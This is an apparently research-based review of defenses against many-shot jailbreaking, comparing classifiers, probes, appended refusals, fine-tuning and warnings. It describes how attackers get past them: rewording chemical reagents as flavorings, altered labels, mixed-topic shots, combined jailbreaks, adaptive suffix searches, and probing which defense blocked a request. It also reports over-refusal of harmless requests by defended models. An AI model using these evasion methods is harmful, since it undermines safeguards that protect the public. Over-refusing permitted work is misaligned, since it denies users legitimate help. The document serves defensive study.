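Attackers later exploited a weakness in classifiers that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that made the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings, so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt. The researchers switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older one. At the older rate they would have found about 4, so chance could explain the difference. The change also means that the classifier checking the answer once again reads the whole prompt, including any harmful shots.

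The final system has two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the main model already produces. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. On a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the first stage can flag about 110 exchanges for every one flagged for refusal. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were an attack, the system would still flag 5 in 10,000, and at least four of those five refusals would be mistakes.

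Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on this system, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. This may be partly because the two stages complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which can help the second check catch what the first misses.

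Probes can have trouble with long prompts too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over every token, 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 make up 1% of the result. One of their new designs instead takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, which works much like checking the prompt in chunks.

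Kramár and colleagues also used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This produced fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defense.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe uses a moving average, so dilution should affect it less than a probe that averages over the whole prompt. But when they compared probes with other classifiers, they limited the test conversations to 20,000 tokens, which fits about 60 shots of the length used against Claude 2.0. The longest attacks on that model contained 205 shots.

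## Reformatted and combined attacks

Most of the results so far come from standard many-shot prompts, which researchers wrote without any particular defense in mind. An attacker can also reformat the prompt, keeping the long series of harmful examples but presenting it differently, for example with other speaker labels. They can combine the examples with a separate jailbreak, or find out which defense the developer uses and adapt the attack to get around it.

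These tests are easy to confuse, but a defense can pass one and fail another. A model trained on many formats may still comply with a combined attack, and a defense that stops every published attack may fail against someone who has read its source code. The word "adaptive" adds to the confusion because researchers also use it for attacks in which a second language model rewrites a request after each refusal. The second model adjusts to the replies, but may not be told that a defense exists.

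### Changing the labels, language or topic

A developer could refuse any prompt that contains the repeated user and assistant turns of the standard attack. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether the attack needs those turns. They swapped the two labels, replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and tried a version in another language. All these tests used the insult examples on Claude 2.0, with no added defense and at most a few dozen shots.

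Each change moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same, so a long enough prompt should work in any of these formats. The changes also seemed to help the attacker. Anil and colleagues suggest this is because the unusual formats were further from the conversations in Claude's safety training. If so, a developer who blocks only the standard format could push attackers toward formats that work better.

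The language result is hard to interpret because Anil and colleagues describe the experiment in two ways. In the April 2024 paper, they write that they translated the dialogues, but in the NeurIPS version they write that they translated only the user and assistant labels. Translating whole dialogues would show whether the attack works in languages with less safety training. If the later description is right, the experiment provides no evidence about shots written in another language.

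By contrast, made-up labels weakened the attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because the model is too weak to parse unfamiliar labels. They expect fine-tuning to have a clearer advantage over input sanitization in larger models, which would be better at working out who is speaking.

An attacker can also use shots on a different topic from the final request. This helps someone who wants dangerous information and so has no correct examples of it to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 deceptive questions after shots from other categories. Shots about discrimination alone did not work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as shots about deception. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could be a "universal" jailbreak that an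 attacker could reuse for any request.

Classifiers that check prompts for a single topic can miss attacks whose shots are about other topics. A classifier that covers only chemical weapons may find nothing to flag in 200 shots about fraud and hate speech, and the one relevant question comes at the end. A classifier that checks the answer doesn't have this problem, because the answer has to be about the topic the attacker cares about.

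### Adding another jailbreak

Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with two other kinds of jailbreak. The first puts a model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. When they applied it to every shot, Claude 2.0 gave more harmful answers about illegal or regulated goods at every prompt length they tested.

The other was an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an automated search finds using the model's gradients. The suffix made harmful answers far more likely when there were no shots, but it had much less effect in longer prompts. The researchers suspect that it worked only at a particular position, and each added shot moved it.

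This is weak evidence that suffixes and long prompts don't work well together. Anil and colleagues think a search designed for many-shot prompts might find a suffix that works well in them. In the NeurIPS version, they add that they tested the combination in only one order, which could have affected the result.

In the separate HarmBench experiment, the standard attack succeeded on 31% of the 200 requests at 128 shots. Combining it with other attacks, by using their prompts to rephrase the questions, raised this to around 40%. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Success rates also rose at other prompt lengths in the main experiment, which makes a real effect more likely.

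The effect was modest, though. In the main experiment on Claude 2.0, the average success rate rose by about 18 percentage points with each doubling from 32 to 128 shots. If HarmBench requests follow a similar trend, a nine-point gain corresponds to half a doubling, so 128 shots with the other jailbreaks would work about as well as 180 without them, making the prompt roughly 30% shorter.

Choosing shots from the same category as the final question also helped on HarmBench, mainly in short prompts, but the researchers concluded that it "neither makes nor breaks the attack". They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from low success rates in particular categories, because the categories with the lowest rates had the fewest distinct requests and so appeared least often among the shots.

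### How a combined attack uses up a safety margin

In the power law, C sets the intercept. If training multiplies C by some factor, a jailbreak that divides C by the same factor exactly undoes that training.

With a slope of 0.25 and no floor, the 30% reduction in shots on HarmBench would correspond to lowering C by about 8%. The published success rates roughly suggest that the warnings on Claude 2.0 raised the number of shots needed by a factor of about 15. If so, the combined attack would lower that factor to about 11, leaving most of the protection in place. But the researchers tested the attack on an undefended model, and a jailbreak that interferes with the warnings themselves could weaken the protection much more.

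With a slope of 0.1, the same 8% reduction in C would cut the number of shots needed by more than half. If the slope were zero, adding shots would have no effect, so another jailbreak would either work without any shots or fail no matter how many were added. A developer who trains away the effect of the shots therefore still has to defend against every attack that works without them.

### What the fine-tuned Llama was tested on

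Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning has been tested more directly against reformatting than the other defenses against many-shot jailbreaking. The fine-tuned model resisted nearly all attacks with made-up labels, which it had also seen in training.

However, the test labels seem to have come from the same set of plausible-looking labels used in training, so the test shows only that the model can handle new prompts with a familiar kind of variation. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test swapped labels, other languages or shots from a mixture of sources. They write that a model fine-tuned without the made-up labels does not generalize beyond its training set, which is a reason to worry about any other format that the training data leaves out.

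They also didn't report any combined attacks. In their tests with no shots, the fine-tuned model responded appropriately to 96% to 100% of the harmful questions and the untuned one to 92% to 99%, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Since fine-tuning barely changed how the model handled a harmful question on its own, there is little reason to expect it to help against an unrelated jailbreak.

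*Constitutional adapters* also shows the risk of training on particular attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained adapters and steering vectors on examples of refused requests and successful jailbreaks, but these generalized poorly to unseen jailbreaks. Adapters trained on stories and advice about ethical behavior did better, although those texts contained no jailbreaks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the full set of model weights, which is far larger than an adapter, so their fine-tuning may generalize better than the failed adapters did. Still, adding more general examples of good behavior to the training data seems sensible.

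### Warnings against other attacks

Anil and colleagues report no test of the Cautionary Warning Defense against reformatted or combined attacks, although they tested the defense and these attacks separately. The 2% attack success rate therefore applies only to the standard format. The lack of a test against many-shot jailbreaking combined with conflicting instructions is especially important, because the warning is itself an instruction and the added jailbreak is designed to make the model prioritize some instructions over others.

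The closest evidence comes from *Constitutional adapters*, in which Lowet and Kurzeja tested system prompts on Qwen3.5-4B against attackers with different amounts of feedback. None of the attacks was many-shot jailbreaking.

System prompts protected the model about as well as the adapters did against four fixed jailbreaks, which used disguises such as computer code and partial translation, and against an attacker who tried many random variants of a request. They were less effective than the adapters against PAIR, in which another language model refines the request after each failure.

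The gap was widest for Crescendo and ActorAttack, which work toward a harmful answer over several turns. Adapters and steering methods trained on the constitution texts did much better than system prompts against these attacks. They raised the share that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, or about 30 points after subtracting the effect of the control texts.

A warning may fail in a conversation of several turns because the attacker learns from the replies, or because more text separates the system prompt from the answer. Lowet and Kurzeja found that harmless filler alone could remove a system prompt's benefit. PAIR is better evidence for the effect of feedback because it sends each attempt as a single message. The Cautionary Warning Defense also ends with a reminder right before the answer, which should help when the system prompt is far away, but not necessarily when an attacker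 keeps revising the request.

Lowet and Kurzeja also did not test the adapters against the hardest case, attackers who can inspect an adapter and optimize against it, because they designed the adapters for a provider that controls the running model. The benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

### SafeEnd against three other attacks

Chen and colleagues also tested their appended refusal against PANDAS, Crescendo and X-Teaming. PANDAS is a strengthened many-shot attack that adds approving remarks to the invented dialogue and chooses the topics of its shots more carefully. In Crescendo, the attacker escalates gradually over a conversation. In X-Teaming, several language models jointly plan and revise the attack. The table shows the range of success rates across four models and two collections of requests.

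| Attack | No defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Standard many-shot | 10.1–74.8% | 3.5–4.5% |
| PANDAS | 10.5–96.0% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Crescendo | 46.0–100% | 0% |
| X-Teaming | 36.4–96.2% | 0% |

PANDAS is the best test of a stronger many-shot prompt. On AdvBench, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and no defense, its success rate was 21 percentage points higher than the standard attack's. With SafeEnd, the difference was 0.4 points. With the better of the two training-based defenses in the comparison, the difference was 8.5 points, and PANDAS succeeded 38% of the time. Both training-based defenses were designed for multi-turn conversations, but even against the multi-turn attacks Crescendo and X-Teaming, they left success rates of 24.5% to 37% on this model.

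Surprisingly, Crescendo and X-Teaming never succeeded against any defended model on either collection, even though Crescendo had succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-4o on AdvBench without a defense. The refusal's position mattered here too. Against Llama on HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded 71.5% of the time with the refusal at the start, 55.8% with it in the middle and 0% with it at the end.

About 4% of many-shot attacks still succeed. These results count against the idea that those successes have little to do with the shots, because a few of the other attacks would then be expected to succeed too. Either the remaining successes do depend on the shots, or SafeEnd also affects the conversations in another way, for instance by interrupting the gradual escalation.

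All three attacks existed before SafeEnd, and there is no sign that any of the attackers knew about it. X-Teaming can change its approach when a model refuses, so it is adaptive in the weaker sense, but its developers did not design it to overcome an appended refusal. Chen and colleagues report no attack built for that purpose and recommend testing against more adaptive adversaries.

SafeEnd uses the same request and refusal for every prompt, and both are public, along with the code. An attacker with a copy of Llama can therefore test attacks against the exact text. A developer could use a private or changing set of refusals instead, but that would need to be tested separately.

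### When the attacker knows the defense

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested what happens when an attacker does have that knowledge. They replaced the vague goal of avoiding harmful answers with a simple rule that the model must never write the word "purple". This makes failure unambiguous, so a successful attack shows that the defense could not enforce its own rule.

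The researchers used three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each and wrote thousands of questions that tend to bring up the word, such as questions about mixing colors. Without a defense, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning them with direct preference optimization, on pairs of answers with and without the word, reduced the rate to zero.

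The attacker in this experiment had full access to the weights and searched for adversarial suffixes, which is a different attack from many-shot jailbreaking. With a suffix made for the fine-tuned model, at least 96.5% of answers contained the word again. Kim and colleagues then tried further defenses on top of the fine-tuning and adapted the attack to each one. The table shows how often the word appeared, as a range over the three models.

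| Added defense | Ordinary questions | Existing kind of suffix attack | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training, with suffixes in the prompts | 0–0.7% | 0% | 91.3–100% |
| Four example refusals before the question | 0% | 0–100% | 93.3–100% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0% | 0–0.4% | 62.5–89.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 75.8–100% |

Three of these defenses would look almost perfect without the last column. The training result is the most striking. The trained model resisted every test suffix, including ones it had not seen in training, but only because they were the same kind as the training suffixes. When the attacker searched again using the newly trained model, the protection nearly disappeared.

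The training did make the attack require more computation. For one model, the search originally needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps. After fine-tuning, it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after the additional training, 300 tokens and 2,300 steps. This increase resembles a higher intercept in many-shot jailbreaking.

One model, Llama-2-chat, resisted the new search when the attacker used the prompt template from its training. When the attacker left out the template during the search, the model wrote the word in 92.3% of its answers. This change of format was part of the adaptation, and a developer who tested only the standard template would have missed the weakness.

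It is unclear how far these results apply to many-shot jailbreaking. The models were small and are now old, and attackers usually can't see a commercial model's weights. Kim and colleagues respond that attacks found on one model often work on others. The example refusals most closely resemble a defense against many-shot prompts, but they came before the question, where refusals also worked badly for Chen and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SafeEnd would fail in the same way.

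Many-shot attackers don't need a search that uses the model's weights. If they suspect a defense, they can add shots, change the labels or include another jailbreak, and try again. Many-shot prompts also get past perplexity filters without the kind of modification that Kim and colleagues had to make to their suffix attack.

More realistic adaptive attackers have tested classifiers. They rarely found a serious weakness in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but the improvements to Google DeepMind's probes did not significantly hinder attackers. Neither result is specific to many-shot prompts.

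Kim and colleagues consider output filtering the only robust defense for the Purple Problem. A program can search each answer for the word "purple" and reject any answer that contains it. This also supports checking answers as a defense against many-shot attacks, because the program will find the word however many shots the prompt contains.

Real harms are much harder to define than a color word. HarmBench's classifier rejected 64.3% of a model's answers in an ordinary reading test when Kim and colleagues used it as a filter. A filter can also miss harmful answers with unexpected wording, as happened when attackers made a model refer to chemicals as food flavorings. An attacker who knows about an output filter will therefore look for harmful answers that it doesn't recognize, and a long prompt full of examples is one way to teach a model to write them.

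## Costs in refusals, lost learning, delay and access

Almost everyone who prompts a language model has a harmless purpose, so a defense's drawbacks mostly affect ordinary users. They may get more refusals and worse or slower answers, and the developer may pay more to run the model. Some defenses also require access that many developers don't have.

### Over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Ackerman and Panickssery tested their fine-tuned Llama model on requests from OR-Bench, a public collection. They sampled 200 harmless requests that models often refuse and 200 toxic ones that a model should refuse. Fine-tuning significantly reduced refusals of the harmless requests. The model also refused slightly more of the toxic ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

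This is surprising, since more than half of the training examples were attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The ordinary conversations in the rest of the training set may explain it. In *Constitutional adapters*, training on texts about careful everyday work, with no ethical content, sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests but also made jailbreaks more successful. The ordinary conversations in Ackerman and Panickssery's training set may also have made the model less likely to refuse in general, while the attack examples kept it refusing harmful requests.

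Chen and colleagues got a very different result for MUSE, one of the two training-based defenses against multi-turn attacks that they compared with SafeEnd. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and OKTest, which covers more everyday questions.

| Model and test | No defense | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 9.0% | 28.0% | 9.2% |
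| Llama-3.1-8B, OKTest | 8.0% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 19.3% | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OKTest | 1.6% | 11.6% | 3.2% |

Both fine-tuning experiments used the same Llama model, so training a model to resist attacks doesn't always cause over-refusal. The effect may depend on the kind of attack. Multi-turn attacks often start with innocent-looking questions, and a model that learns to refuse those may also refuse harmless requests. Many-shot attacks are openly harmful from the first example, so a model can learn to refuse them without refusing borderline questions more often.

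SafeEnd had almost no effect on three of the four results and doubled a very low rate on the fourth. However, neither paper reports a test on harmless prompts that resemble a many-shot attack, such as 200 abusive messages that a moderator wants sorted by type. A defense against many-shot jailbreaking seems most likely to cause mistakes on such prompts.

The constitutional adapters raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points on XSTest and the harder part of OR-Bench. Lowet and Kurzeja counted a partial refusal as half, so a 10-point rise could mean that 10% of requests went from a full answer to a refusal, or that 20% went from a full answer to a partial one. Lowering the adapter's strength reduced over-refusal but also weakened the protection. A provider could therefore use a weak setting for most users and a stronger one for accounts that keep attempting jailbreaks.

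System prompts raised over-refusal somewhat less than the adapters did. The Cautionary Warning Defense probably causes some extra refusals, because its warning also tells the model to be careful, but Anil and colleagues left its effect on the model's usefulness for future work. However, the system prompt results come from a model with 4 billion weights, and a larger model might be better at telling when caution is unnecessary.

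Sharma and colleagues tested the practical version of their classifiers on 5,000 conversations from real Claude.ai traffic. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, the increase was not statistically significant. The effect was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as expected for a system designed to block information about chemical weapons.

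Covering more subjects raises the false-positive rate. A version of the same system that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a rate of about 1.74%. Many-shot jailbreaking can target any subject, so a classifier meant to stop all of it would have to cover fraud, hate speech and many other subjects, and would probably make more mistakes.

The 2026 system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured when they rebuilt the older design and ran it on production traffic. They also compare the new rate with the earlier rate of 0.38%, which suggests a much larger improvement, more than sevenfold. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed much more computing.

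These rates aren't comparable with the 28% for MUSE, because XSTest consists of requests chosen to cause mistakes. Benchmarks of a few hundred requests are also too small to find rare problems that would still matter to a large provider. If a warning caused one extra refusal in every 200 ordinary prompts, a test with 200 prompts could easily miss the increase, which would be ten times the refusal rate of the 2026 classifiers.

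### Learning from useful examples

A company might paste in 200 customer complaints, each followed by the category its staff chose, and ask the model to categorize one more. This prompt has the same structure as a many-shot attack. Fine-tuning on attacks rewards the model for breaking the pattern, which could teach it either to avoid imitating harmful behavior or to pay less attention to long series of examples in general. Both would work equally well on the attacks, so the training set also needs prompts with useful examples that the model has to follow.

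Anil and colleagues' fine-tuning can't show which of the two a successful defense would teach, because harmful examples still influenced their model about as much as before. The model did stop gaining from harmless examples, but only because it already gave harmless answers without them. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model is a better test because its slope did flatten.

The model received between 1 and 64 examples of a puzzle. Each example had 16 ones and zeros, followed by a matching sequence of the words "even" and "odd". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples. In earlier trials, more examples had improved performance up to a point, as expected in a test of in-context learning. The fine-tuned and untuned models did about equally well.

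This rules out a general collapse of in-context learning, but the model had trained on a similar task. Ackerman and Panickssery had included number-sequence puzzles in the training set, also with all the examples inside one user message. The model could have learned to follow numeric examples but disregard conversational ones. If so, it would pass this test and still do badly on the customer complaints.

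A better test would use many kinds of text, with hundreds of examples per prompt, including some that differ from how the model normally responds. For instance, a novelist might supply 50 lines of dialogue from a rude butler and ask for the next one. This prompt resembles the insult attack used in training, so the model may well write a polite line instead. Some developers would accept that loss, but they should know about it before release.

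Added text can interfere with learning in a particular prompt, but it can't permanently damage a model's ability to learn. If a developer used SafeEnd with the customer complaints, the last example before the answer would be a refusal instead of a category. Chen and colleagues tested questions about long documents but don't report a test in which the model had to learn a task from a long series of examples. This would be worth testing because SafeEnd may rely on the heavy weight models give to the last example.

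### The quality of ordinary answers

Chen and colleagues also measured how each defense affected general ability. The table shows part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Higher scores are better. MTSA is the other training-based defense in their comparison.

| Test | No defense | MTSA | MUSE | In-Context Defense | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
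| Advanced science (GPQA) | 29.5 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| Questions across documents (Loong) | 28.4 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Long documents (LongBench v2) | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 26.8 |

The training-based defenses reduced these scores by about 2 to 4 points, and SafeEnd reduced them by half a point or less. Across four models and seven benchmarks, SafeEnd lowered all 28 scores, but never by more than 0.7 points. Some scores should have risen by chance alone, so the loss is probably real but very small.

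Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning seems to have done less damage than MTSA or MUSE, but their test was too imprecise to be sure. The average score on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of 10, fell from 7.85 to 7.73. Given the margin of error, the true loss could be as large as 0.57 points. MUSE lowered the score on the same benchmark by 0.5 points in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the two methods could have done equal damage.

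A direct comparison of the replies was less favorable. Ackerman and Panickssery asked their two judges which model's reply was more appropriate, showing them each pair of replies in both orders.

| Kind of conversation | Preferred fine-tuned | Preferred untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from Chatbot Arena | 18–22% | 53% |
| Series of unrelated friendly exchanges | 20–23% | 52–59% |
| Refusals, first set | 48–52% | 29–36% |
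| Refusals, second set | 67–70% | 11–15% |

Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare chatbots, so the first row is the closest to ordinary use. In that row, both judges preferred the untuned model more than twice as often as the fine-tuned one. They preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, although on the first set only one judge's preference was statistically significant. The untuned model tended to give short, generic refusals, while the fine-tuned one responded to the particular request and tried to be helpful.

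The judges may have preferred the untuned model's ordinary answers mostly for their style. When they rated replies one at a time, they found neither model's replies more appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery noticed that the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. They suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier replies act as examples of how to respond. A more worrying possibility is that a model that has learned to disregard an earlier assistant's behavior is also worse at keeping up a useful style. Comparing the two models' replies to opening messages, with no earlier conversation to imitate, would help show whether this is happening.

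The constitutional adapters caused little or no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but they lowered scores in coding and tool use. The size of the loss varied between training runs and adapter types. For an agent that writes software or operates other programs, these losses could matter more than a few extra refusals.

### Delay and computing

Fine-tuning takes computing time once, while added text and classifiers take some on every request. Chen and colleagues measured both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 64-shot prompts to measure the delays.

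| Defense | Training time | Added delay per request |
|---|---|---|
| MTSA | 5.5 hours | – |
| MUSE | 4.2 hours | – |
| SafeEnd | – | 0.05 seconds |
| In-Context Defense, ten refusals | – | 0.3 seconds |
| Perplexity filter | – | 0.9 seconds |
| Goal Prioritization | – | 7.5 seconds |

Goal Prioritization is slow in Chen and colleagues' setup because the model writes five possible answers and ranks them. A user would notice that delay, but not one of 0.05 seconds.

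For a busy service, training may still take less time overall than adding text to every request. SafeEnd adds 0.05 seconds per request, so its total delay matches the 4.2 hours of MUSE training after about 300,000 requests. This comparison is rough because the training may have used different hardware and a server can process many requests at once. A developer also has to repeat the training for each new model, whereas Chen and colleagues used the same refusal on every model they tested.

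SafeEnd adds the same text, about two short sentences, to every prompt, so its delay depends less on the prompt's length. A perplexity filter has to process the whole prompt an extra time, so its delay would be much longer for a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens.

The early Constitutional Classifiers had the same problem, since one classifier had to read every prompt. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on sampled Claude.ai traffic and assuming a setup that reuses earlier computation.

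Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. This increased compute use by 50%, because a larger model now had to check the answers too. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. With other improvements, this reduced compute use to 27.8% of the original system's. The small classifier still had to read everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

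The probe removed most of that computation by reusing activations the main model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

The final system needed 3.5% of the computing of the older design. If that design still added 23.7% to the main model's computing, the new one adds about 0.8%. This is close to the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. An earlier paper by Cunningham and others, cited by Kramár and colleagues, found that a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more computing than the probe alone.

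Checking the answer can also delay it if the user has to wait until the whole answer is ready. Sharma and colleagues' system avoids this by scoring the answer token by token, but the user may see part of an answer before the classifier stops it. When the researchers paid invited participants to look for jailbreaks, an error in the software around the classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after an answer had been flagged.

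### Who can apply each defense

| Defense | What the defender must control | If someone else runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on attacks | The weights | It remains unless further training removes it |
| Constitutional adapter | The weights and the running model | The new host can leave it out |
| Input sanitization | The user's text before the model reads it | The new host has to do it again |
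| Warning or appended refusal | The final prompt | The new host has to add it again |
| Separate classifier | The prompt, the answer or both | The new host has to run one |
| Probe | The model's activations | The new host has to run one |

Fine-tuning is the only one of these defenses that comes with a downloaded model by default. It protects people who run the model without thinking about attacks, but it does little against someone who wants harmful answers and knows how to remove the protection with further training.

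The same risk can arise without downloadable weights if a provider lets customers fine-tune its models. Anil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers may have strong commercial reasons to offer fine-tuning, even though it can override a model's safety training. The provider can still screen the customer's version with a classifier.

An adapter is more portable than a full fine-tune. Lowet and Kurzeja trained most of theirs on base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, and then attached them to the finished versions without further training. A developer could therefore prepare an adapter while the rest of the model's training continues.

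Defenses that add text to the prompt require the least access. Chen and colleagues used SafeEnd on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their APIs, without access to the models' weights or token probabilities. The perplexity filter requires token probabilities, so they could run it only on Llama and Qwen, although a developer could calculate perplexity with a separate open model. They also warn that the refusal SafeEnd appends may interact with an application's formatting or system prompt.

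A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model can add a warning to everything its users send, but the warning protects only that chatbot. In the basic form of many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker uses the API directly, so the attacker may be the customer who writes the whole prompt. Then only the company that runs the model can add text to the prompt or check it before the model answers.

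## Why developers combine the defenses or choose one

A company that runs its own model can use every defense described so far, and it has to decide how many are worth using. The usual argument for using several is that every defense lets some attacks through. If different defenses let different attacks through, an attack is less likely to get past two of them than one.

The warnings on Claude 2.0 left a 2% attack success rate, and SafeEnd left about 4%. It is much less certain whether defenses fail on different prompts.

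### How much a second defense adds

Suppose one defense lets through 2% of attacks and another lets through 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.2% of attacks. If every attack that beats the first also beats the second, 2% still get through and the second defense adds nothing. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

The developer therefore needs to know how often the second defense fails on attacks that the first one misses. Its average failure rate of 10% can be a poor estimate of this.

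| Second defense's failure rate on attacks that beat the first | Attacks that beat both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 2% |

In the 50% row, the correlation between the two defenses' failures is only about 0.19, yet five times as many attacks succeed as would if the failures were independent. This overlap is also hard to measure, because a test with 256 attacks would include about five that beat the first defense, which is too few for a precise estimate.

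Ackerman and Panickssery's results give some reason to doubt that the two defenses fail independently. On harmful questions from the same source as the training data, the failure rate was 1% with stripped role labels alone and 2% with fine-tuning alone. If the failures were independent, the combined rate would be 0.02%, but the judges counted two or three failures in 100 with both defenses. Some of those may be judging errors, and others may come from questions that the model would have answered badly without any shots, which neither defense is meant to fix.

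Defenses that share a component seem especially likely to fail together. Fine-tuning and an added warning both rely on the same model to refuse, so a jailbreak that weakens its refusals weakens both. A probe uses the main model's activations, and Anthropic describes its probes as detecting internal patterns that mean roughly "this seems harmful". Chen and colleagues found that harmful shots push a question's representation toward those of harmless questions, so a probe that relied on that representation might miss an attack for the same reason that the model answers. The probe could still detect the attack from the shots or the answer, which are also harmful. A separate classifier that reads only the answer shares less with the main model, so it is probably a better defense to combine with fine-tuning.

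Even defenses that fail on different prompts don't always work better together, because one can interfere with another. For example, if a guard model mistakenly reports that a harmful prompt is safe, that report can make the main model more likely to comply.

How the checks are combined also affects how many attacks get through. If either of two independent checks can block a prompt, an attack has to beat both and 0.2% get through, but if both checks must agree to block it, beating one is enough and 11.8% get through. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, an attack that the first stage classifies as harmless with high confidence never reaches the second.

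For harmless prompts, by contrast, it is better for the two checks' mistakes to overlap. If either check can block a prompt and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, together they block 2% of them when the mistakes never overlap and 1% when they always do. Ideally, the two checks would miss different attacks and wrongly flag the same harmless prompts, but there is no obvious way to get both.

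### Why attackers look for the overlap

A defense's failure rate depends on the set of attacks it faces, and attackers can change that set. Suppose 90% of attacks copy well-known prompts, 10% are new prompts by skilled attackers, and the two defenses fail independently within each group.

| | Copied prompts | Skilled attackers' prompts | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defense fails | 1% | 11% | 2% |
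| Second defense fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Both fail | 0.05% | 6.05% | 0.65% |

The defenses still fail 2% and 10% of the time on average, but 0.65% of attacks beat both, more than three times the rate expected if their failures were independent. As other people copy the skilled attackers' prompts, the rate climbs toward 6%. That is higher than the rate for complete overlap in the first table, where the mix of attacks stayed fixed. The second defense still helps, since 11% of these prompts would beat the first one alone.

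If the two defenses fail independently, an attacker trying prompts at random would need about 500 attempts to beat both. An attacker who can tell which defense blocked a prompt, and can beat each one separately, might need about 50 attempts for the first and 10 for the second. A developer can make this harder by giving the same reply whichever defense blocked the prompt.

However, customers often need to know the difference. Anthropic's API returns a special status when its safety classifiers decline a request. Software built on the model can use that status to decide what to do next, but an attacker with API access can also read it.

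TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* reports that the successful attacks on the Constitutional Classifiers worked around them, for example by replacing references to extracting a toxin with references to protein. The same rewording could also make a request look more innocent to the main model and so weaken two defenses at once.

Anthropic also tries to find successful jailbreaks before many people can copy them. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic lists rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks, contractors who watch public forums and black markets for signs of them, and a set of rapid responses. In the example above, these measures would help keep the attack success rate closer to 0.65% than to 6%.

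### What each kind of developer can choose

A company that hosts a model has the widest choice of defenses, even if another company trained it. For example, a firm that downloads Llama and sells access to it can fine-tune the weights, strip role labels, add a refusal after each prompt and run classifiers on inputs and outputs.

Customers who use a model through an API can screen and change what their own users send. Anthropic's guide for them, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, suggests having a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, check each input first. The sample prompt puts the user's text first and ends with the question of whether it is harmful. That order seems sensible for long prompts, given how much position mattered in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

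The guide also tells customers to restrict the small model's reply to a true-or-false field. This should prevent most of the invalid verdicts that one classifier produced in the *LongGuard* tests, although the verdict can still be wrong. Sometimes Haiku's own safety classifiers decline to process the text, and Anthropic advises customers to treat such a refusal as a sign of harm.

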